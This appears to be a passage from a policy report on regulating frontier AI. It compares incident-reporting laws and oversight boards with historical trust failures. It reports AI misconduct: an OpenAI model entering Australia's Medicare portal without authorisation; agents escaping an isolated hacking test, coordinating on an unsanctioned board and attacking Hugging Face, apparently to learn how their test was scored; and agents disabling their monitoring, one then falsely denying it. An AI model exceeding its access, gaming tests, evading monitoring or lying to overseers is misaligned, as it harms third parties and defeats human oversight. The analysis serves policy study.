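Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show what these rules might reveal and what they would miss. On 18 June, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might have been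 affected.

The government was also slow to tell the public. It revealed the breach on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI had told officials about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found signs of delay in officials' emails and texts.

OpenAI said the model, which was researching healthcare costs, had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that investigators were still examining this claim and that OpenAI's published account did not support it. OpenAI and Albanese both said there was no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

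SB 53 was already in force, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was hurt, there was no sign of damage on the scale of $1 billion, and neither side said the model had deceived OpenAI. The shorter deadlines in New York's and Illinois's laws would have made no difference, because those laws use the same definition.

OpenAI would not have had to tell Australia even about a reportable breach. It would have reported the breach to California's Office of Emergency Services. California's law lets the state pass reports to its legislature, governor and agencies and to the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model has entered, which needs to know most urgently.

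Services Australia can use its own server records to check what the model reached, but not when OpenAI's staff first noticed the breach. The 84 days run from the breach, so the date staff noticed it would show whether OpenAI was slow to detect it or slow to admit it. An Illinois auditor might be able to see the internal records when checking how the company responds to incidents, but the company could try to justify redacting the details. The European Commission can demand documents directly if the model falls under EU law.

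### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test of their hacking skills. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the agents reached five customer datasets.

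OpenAI disclosed this incident much faster than the Medicare breach. It announced the attack on 21 July and published a report on 26 August. But Hugging Face could examine its own servers, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board before about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). Hugging Face's own investigation indicated that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

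The difference shows what outside access can add. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its systems, while METR examined the agents' reasoning and how they worked together. OpenAI deserves credit for an investigation whose findings were embarrassing. But no American law required it to give outsiders access, and another developer could refuse. Without subpoena power, a voluntary investigator also cannot force a company to hand over records.

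It is debatable whether SB 53 required a report. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they did so by deception, or that this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could also argue that the attack happened during an evaluation, but the exception for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking skills while keeping the agents off the internet.

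An incident that OpenAI disclosed in October fits the legal definition better. Agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). One of them then falsely denied it, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026). The law keeps any report OpenAI made to the state confidential, and January's anonymised summary may not show whether it made one.

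On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. He is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of any profits, and court orders to change how OpenAI works.

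The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, voluntary disclosure left out about two-thirds of the incidents the company knew about. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial or still under review, and the count depends on how one defines losing control. An outside auditor could review the full list and judge whether the company had good reasons for leaving incidents out.

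OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening its safeguards and creating a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. He also said it would keep working with Bonta's office. His point about other labs is a fair argument for rules that cover the whole industry, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI's public list was incomplete.

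### Objections to the rules

One complaint is that the laws produce paperwork without scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues discuss this as "transparency washing", and reply that journalists, researchers and campaigners can use public documents to hold companies to account. Outsiders can do this with published frameworks, by comparing them with each other and with what the companies do, but incident reports are confidential, so the public depends on a state emergency office to understand the ones it receives. The complaint is therefore largely right about California's law, which has no audit, and less so about Illinois's.

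Another concern is that developers will choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most obvious pressure, and an outside firm is more independent of the developer than Boeing's authorised staff were of Boeing. But an auditor that wants to keep a client still has a reason to be lenient, and few organisations know enough about frontier models to do the work. A regulator could instead choose the auditors and recover the cost from the industry. New York and Illinois could do this in the same way that they already charge large developers for the cost of running their laws.

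Companies also have secrets to protect. A detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help criminals, and rivals could copy a training method. Bommasani and colleagues answer that publishing what competitors already know does a company little harm, and that a government with good security can receive the rest in confidence. They also recommend warning those who can fix a flaw before describing it publicly. All three laws let developers redact text to protect trade secrets and security, but developers must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for at least five years. Letting a developer redact the audit report it sends to Illinois's attorney general is harder to justify, since state law already exempts the full version from public records requests.

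Developers may also object to the burden and delay. The burden looks modest because the main duties fall only on companies with large revenues, which already produce much of the information for their own use. The three laws share most of their wording, and a developer can satisfy the incident rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard if the state has approved one. The state laws need not delay a release, since companies can publish the required documents on the same day as the model.

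The MONITOR Act would impose a bigger burden by requiring approval before release. Most Americans tell pollsters they would accept slower development in return for independent safety standards, but delays could also hold back a model that helps doctors or finds security flaws. The FAA took almost a decade to certify the Boeing 737 MAX 7, and a frontier model can be out of date within months. The regulator would need enough experts to reach a decision in weeks, and would compete with developers to hire them.

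## What the cases share and what carries over to frontier AI

Most rules that legislators have written or proposed for frontier AI have older counterparts. For example, approval before release resembles aircraft certification, and incident reporting is routine in aviation and nuclear power. How useful these precedents are depends partly on whether anyone measured their results. In most of the cases, investigators established what damaged trust far more thoroughly than anyone established what restored it.

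| Case | What damaged trust | Main remedy | What people measured afterwards | Evidence that the remedy helped trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US nuclear waste** | Secrecy, broken bargains and an imposed site | Advice to share power, then consent-based siting | Progress towards a site | Very weak |
| **BSE** | Years of reassurance about beef | A new food regulator | Trust in the regulator, 79% in 2025 among people who knew of its work | Moderate, with no baseline |
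| **GM crops** | Unlabelled imports | A late public debate | Participants' opinions of GM crops | Very weak |
| **Fukushima** | Regulatory capture | A new nuclear regulator | Support for restarting reactors | Weak, because fuel prices also rose |
| **737 MAX** | Dangerous software that the FAA did not understand | Tighter rules for delegated certification | Production quality | Very weak |
| **Mobile phones** | Doubts about exposure limits | Precautionary advice | Fear and trust in experiments | Moderate, and mostly unfavourable |
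| **Vaccine clots** | A rare but serious side effect | An openly announced pause | Trust and willingness over weeks | Mixed, and only short-term |

The best evidence covers the effects of messages over minutes or weeks, but a government setting up an AI regulator needs to know how institutions earn trust over decades.

The choice of cases is also biased towards disasters, because governments hold inquiries into them. Regulators that never had a disaster may have behaved in much the same way without anyone noticing. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and repeats the warning in some of them that nobody can rerun history with one decision changed.

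### Where the cases agree

A body that promotes an industry should not also judge its safety, as Britain's agriculture ministry and Japan's industry ministry both did. Boeing's authorised staff faced a similar conflict. Separating the two jobs removed a good reason for distrust, though it may not have created trust.

Outsiders also need their own means of checking. A lawsuit by environmental groups opened the American weapons plants to regulators, and an informant exposed the false earthquake data at Hamaoka. Foreign regulators obtained changes to the 737 MAX that the FAA had not required.

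Disclosing bad news early has an immediate downside, as American health agencies found when demand for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine collapsed. But false reassurance hurt the British government more over BSE, and vague reassurance did not help in the vaccine experiments.

Consultation is worth little once it can no longer change the decision. Eurajoki's council in Finland could refuse a nuclear waste repository, whereas EU law had already settled much of what people discussed in "GM Nation?", the UK's public debate on GM crops.

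Promises also have to outlast the people who make them, as Wyoming's governor insisted over nuclear waste. Britain's Food Standards Agency is a partial exception. It kept most people's trust after ministers took away some of its work, but they didn't change its main duty, which is to protect consumers.

### Where they point in different directions

New agencies have had mixed results in winning public trust. Most people who know Britain's food regulator trust it. Japan's nuclear regulator approved a restart in Niigata, but this did not persuade most people there to accept it. In the 1970s the United States also separated its Nuclear Regulatory Commission from the officials who promoted nuclear power. Yet in 1993 the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force thought people had little more trust and confidence in the commission than in the Department of Energy. A new agency can remove a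 conflict of interest, but it starts without a record and does not improve the reputation of the companies it regulates.

Local vetoes helped Finland and Canada find sites for nuclear waste. Switzerland dropped its cantonal veto and the United States overrode Nevada's, but neither country has built a repository for spent fuel. A veto seems to work when at least one suitable community might want the facility, but it cannot create such a community.

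The phone experiments and the vaccine pause showed that precautions can alarm people as well as reassure them. Yet the British ban on eating the riskiest parts of cattle reduced people's exposure to BSE, whatever it did for trust. The case for a precaution therefore has to rest on the harm it may prevent.

### Frontier AI on the task force's grids

The 1993 task force's two grids cover how to make decisions and how much trust an activity needs. Frontier AI has no single place on either grid because its risks differ so much. The table compares two of these risks: that criminals will use a model to break into computers, and that a model will pass its tests and then act against its developer's wishes.

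| | Criminals use a model for hacking | A model escapes human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Can people predict the results of each option?** | Partly, from past attacks | Hardly |
| **Do they agree on values?** | Mostly | No |
| **How soon can they judge the safeguards?** | Within days or months | Perhaps not for years |
| **How clear is the result?** | Fairly clear | Unclear, because good behaviour may mislead |
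| **Place on the decision grid** | Trial and error | With radioactive waste |
| **Place on the trust grid** | Near goods that buyers can check | With radioactive waste |

Almost everyone agrees that criminals should not be able to shut down a hospital, but people disagree about how much hacking ability to withhold from models, because the defenders of computer systems want it too. Regulators would therefore have to do some bargaining. Break-ins usually come to light, so a regulator can tighten a rule, watch what happens and adjust it. The results are less clear than they are for a faulty kettle, because a victim may never learn which model helped the attacker. Developers' records of how people use their models can partly fill that gap. For this risk, reporting deadlines, access to records and fines can replace much of the trust that the public would otherwise need.

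Loss of control belongs in the worst corner of both grids. Experts disagree about how likely it is, and people disagree about how much benefit to give up to avoid a small chance of disaster. Results are also hard to interpret. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, cites research in which AI systems schemed or falsely appeared to share human objectives. If a model can do that, a year of good behaviour is weaker evidence that it is safe than a year of uneventful flights is for an aircraft. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force noted that trust matters most where people have little basis for confidence, and with loss of control even the developer may have little basis for confidence in its model.

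The grid measures how long people must wait before they can judge whether the safeguards work, not how soon harm could occur. It can therefore compare radioactive waste, which leaks over thousands of years, with an AI system that could go wrong next month. A serious objection to placing loss of control in the grid's worst corner is that small failures may come first. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the public learned something definite about how badly a test environment could fail. If developers disclose such failures, loss of control moves somewhat away from that corner.

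The task force wanted waste managers to work in small steps that outsiders could judge. La Porte added that a repository's design should exceed the regulators' standards by a substantial margin. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a few users first, restrict what it can do on other people's computers, and stop well short of any ability level that evaluators consider dangerous.

### Lessons that carry over whole

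The case for separating promotion from oversight is the same whatever the technology. Governments want AI companies to create jobs and tax revenue, and their armed forces want the companies' models. An official responsible for those aims has a reason to overlook a safety problem, as British and Japanese officials had. This conflict of interest may be worse for AI, because a minister can always argue that a delay would help a rival country.

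The need to keep commitments across changes of leadership also applies fully to frontier AI, and it matters more there than it did for nuclear waste. A rock formation stays the same while scientists study it for 20 years, but a frontier model may be obsolete before outsiders have built up any record of how it behaves. The public therefore has to rely on lasting promises about how the developer and the regulator will treat the next model.

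American practice is fragile in this respect because it rests on an administration's preferences and can end with that administration. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A law is harder to abandon, though Congress could still rewrite it, as it did for nuclear waste. The promise should cover the process and not the technical details, because the tests have to change as models do.

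### Lessons that need changing

AI needs outside checks as much as aircraft do, but inspectors cannot carry them out in the same way. The 737 MAX's MCAS software behaved the same whether or not an inspector was present, whereas a frontier model might behave differently when it is being evaluated. Evaluators therefore need records from real use as well as test results, and they need to keep checking models after release.

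They also need expertise, most of which is inside the companies. Hatz describes proposals for private auditors to examine a company's management and security under public supervision, while a public body runs the model tests that matter most for safety. Private audits may come first in the United States, where developers would again be choosing who checks them. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

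Some checks require little expertise in how models work. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each type of sensitive equipment on an international list of nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. A government that tracks advanced chips could find out who is training a very large model without taking anyone's word for it, but tracking would not show whether the model was safe. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power, or across many scattered sites.

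Early disclosure carries over to frontier AI for most incidents, but the order in which people are told has to change. A health agency can tell everyone about a side effect at once, whereas publicly describing an unrepaired flaw in a model could help criminals. A developer should therefore first tell those who can fix the flaw and those whose systems are at risk, including people abroad. Australia's 84-day wait to hear about the breach of its Medicare portal shows that those at risk are easy to neglect.

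Military secrecy limits disclosure much more. The American weapons programme had security reasons to keep outsiders away from its plants, but the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force thought that doing so signalled to everyone else that the agency would be the sole judge of its own work. Slovic and colleagues argue that the mishandling of military waste helped to create the deep distrust that later obstructed the civilian repository. A scandal over a secret military AI model could similarly damage trust in the rules for civilian models, especially if the same company built both kinds. Military models cannot be fully disclosed to the public, but people who have security clearance and do not report to the armed forces could inspect them.

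Secrecy can also reveal what it was meant to hide. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how some physics journals held back papers on nuclear fission around the start of the Second World War. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, concluded that nuclear weapons must be a serious possibility, and pressed Moscow harder to act.

Involving the public before a decision needs the most adaptation for frontier AI. A town can debate a repository for years because it will take decades to build, but no country could hold a national debate about each new model. The public could instead debate standing rules about, for example, which dangers justify stopping a model and how much delay is acceptable. Regulators could then apply those rules quickly.

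Ordinary people can handle questions of this kind. In June 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a hearing on experiments at Harvard and MIT that combined DNA from different organisms. Leading biologists had already paused the work and drafted safety guidelines, which the federal government adopted for the research it funded, but the city still set up its own review board. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the board met in public twice a week that autumn while scientists explained their plans to non-specialists, and the city could have banned the work if the board had not agreed on acceptable rules. The board called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. The council passed the rules in February 1977, and Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

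The board probably worked partly because the laboratories were in the city, where a leak would have harmed their neighbours. Frontier AI doesn't expose a group of neighbours in this way. But the case shows that lay people can learn enough in a few months to set sensible conditions, and that experts explain their work patiently to people who have the power to stop it.

Lay people may also know things that experts do not. *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies* (Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from Cumbria, in north-west England. After the Chernobyl accident, scientists advised sheep farmers there to protect their flocks from radioactive grass by keeping them out of the valleys. The farmers knew that this was impractical because the pastures had no fences. Similarly, a hospital's technicians might know that staff would ignore a safeguard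 that had worked well in a developer's tests.

Precaution, one of the more disputed lessons, carries over to frontier AI but with different drawbacks. If a regulator suspended one AI model, most users could switch to another, as people could during the vaccine pauses, but the replacement might have weaker safeguards, so the pause might please the public while increasing the danger.

The evidence on new agencies gives limited guidance because Britain and Japan replaced bodies that had failed, while most countries have no frontier AI regulator to replace. A new regulator would start with no record, and people would probably judge it at first by what they already thought of the government. It might have a few years in which most people were undecided. It would have good reason to avoid bad news in that period, since British research on GM food found that bad news outweighs good mainly among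 people without a firm opinion.

### Why a local veto does not carry over

A nuclear waste repository stays where its builders put it, whereas an AI model may do harm on a different continent from the data centre that runs it. People can refuse to use a model, but they cannot opt out of being attacked by someone who does use it. Towns do have a say over data centres, but a town that accepts one is agreeing to the building, the noise and the demand for electricity, not to the models that run inside.

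Whole countries have somewhat more power. Foreign regulators could ground the 737 MAX in their own airspace, and the European Union can order a company to withdraw a model from its market. Grounding a plane removes the danger to people below, but a criminal abroad could still use a withdrawn model against European computers. A technology refused in one setting can also spread in others, as the polygraph, or lie detector, did. Issues in Science and Technology describes how American courts mostly kept it out of criminal trials, while employers and others gave more than a million tests a year by the early 1980s.

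Countries would therefore have to rely partly on each other's checks, which nuclear history suggests is difficult. Hatz cites research on American cooperation with Russia and China over nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required great trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. She also discusses the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. One study in her review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If an AI agreement preserved one country's lead, other countries could reject it for the same reason.

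### An illustration: a board that can suspend a model

A frontier AI board based on the 1993 task force's safety review boards could apply several of the lessons at once. The board described here is hypothetical and set in the United States.

Members of both parties in Congress proposed something similar in July 2026, a law under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill followed OpenAI's hacking incident and would also let the government restrict a model without shutting it down. A single department can act fast, but people who distrust the president would have little reason to trust that department to use the power fairly,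 or to use it at all against a favoured company.

The imaginary board has nine members. Three are specialists in AI or computer security who do not work for a developer. Two come from services that an attack could cripple, such as hospitals and electricity networks, and one represents the states. Two are members of the public, whom the board picks by lot and trains. The developers jointly choose the last member, who cannot vote on an employer's models. Outside groups nominate the specialists, much like La Porte's advice that stakeholders should help select the experts who review an agency's science. Members serve staggered six-year terms, and the president can dismiss them only for misconduct, if the courts allow such a limit. Without that limit, a president could replace the whole board at once, as Kennedy did with the vaccine committee.

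Congress sets the triggers after a public debate:

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| **A model enters someone else's computers without permission** | The board blocks it from acting on outside systems for 72 hours |
| **A model disables or evades its monitoring** | The developer stops the affected uses until it has restored the monitoring and explained the failure |
| **Independent tests find a dangerous ability above an agreed limit** | Only approved users keep access until new safeguards pass a test |
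| **A developer misses a deadline for handing over records** | It cannot take new customers for the model until it complies |

Suppose a model working for a small business breaks into a hospital's computers on a Monday. The developer tells the hospital and the board that day. Three board members can order the 72-hour block, so by Tuesday the model can still answer questions but cannot run commands on outside machines. The board reads the model's activity records, hears from the hospital and questions the engineers, who may speak to it without their managers present. By Friday it must lift the block or find five votes to extend it for up to 30 days. It publishes its reasons either way, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and the developer can appeal to a court.

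The board needs the developer's test results, activity records and incident reports, and a list of essential services that depend on the model. It also needs its own engineers, because its nine members could not interpret these records alone. Large developers pay for this through an annual charge based on revenue. The money goes into a fund that the board controls, so neither a company nor Congress can easily cut off the board's funding after a decision it dislikes.

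An oversight body's power to give orders is important. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board task force examined how the Department of Energy treated advice from its technical overseers. The best predictor of whether the department ignored a recommendation seemed to be whether following it would change the programme's approach or cause serious delay, rather than its technical merit. Developers would probably be most receptive to a purely advisory AI board when its recommendations required little change or delay.

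The board could still fail, because its members might never dare to suspend a model on which thousands of businesses rely. According to the task force, many people similarly could not imagine the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refusing a licence for Yucca Mountain after the government had spent so much on the only available site. Partial suspensions make the decision easier, and so would a rule requiring essential services to keep a second supplier. The board would also soon lose support if it made the opposite mistake and suspended models over trivial incidents.

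Other failures would be harder to prevent. The board could lift a suspension too early if the model behaved well whenever the board examined it. A suspension order would not affect stolen copies, or copies that the developer had published for anyone to download. A board that controlled only deployment would have had no authority over the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because they were in an internal test. Its authority would have to cover risky tests as well as products, and developers would resist that more strongly.

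### What sceptics say

Hatz lists the reasons many critics think nuclear analogies mislead people about AI. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, the technology changes quickly, and governments have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

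She replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, warn against methods that will not work, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of nuclear history as a source of ideas, but it also makes the analogy very hard to refute, because mismatches count as lessons too.

The critics are most persuasive when they object to copying a particular institution, such as by creating an international inspectorate for AI modelled on the one for nuclear materials. Their objections are weaker against lessons about how people judge a regulator, which also appear in the cases of beef, vaccines and aircraft. We can understand why Boeing's engineers hesitated to report bad news without assuming that an AI model resembles a reactor. But the comparison is weaker because people disagree about the danger of AI, whereas the Japanese public needed no persuading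 after Fukushima that a reactor could melt down.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) argues that AI spreads so much more easily than nuclear technology that governance must work at "software speed", and that traditional treaties may be too slow. The argument applies even more strongly to trust. The 1993 task force expected the Department of Energy to need the commitment of several successive secretaries to build public trust, and a frontier developer may release several generations of models during one secretary's tenure.

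This is a good reason not to make AI safety depend on winning trust first. Deadlines, inspections and the power to suspend a model can start to work while most people still distrust everyone involved. Public involvement need not take decades either, since Cambridge went from its first hearing to a law in eight months. But the city asked the universities to hold off on the riskier experiments during that time. Competing AI developers are unlikely to wait eight months unless a government makes them.

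The most hostile criticism is that trust-building helps win acceptance for a technology that governments should stop, because every audit and advisory board makes continued development look responsible. Some politicians want to stop part of that development. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

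The suspicion has some basis in history, since governments have used trust-building to try to persuade communities to accept nuclear waste. One way to test a process is to ask whether it could end in a refusal. Eurajoki's vote could have, but the British debate on GM crops could not have produced the general ban that many participants wanted. By that standard, an AI board that can only attach conditions to a release deserves the suspicion, while one that can keep a model off the market deserves less of it.

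Opponents of superintelligence would also need a regulator that people trusted. It would have to find secret projects and assure each company that its rivals were obeying the ban. The bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. That department would need inspectors, access to companies' records and protection for informants, much as a regulator that licensed the same models would.
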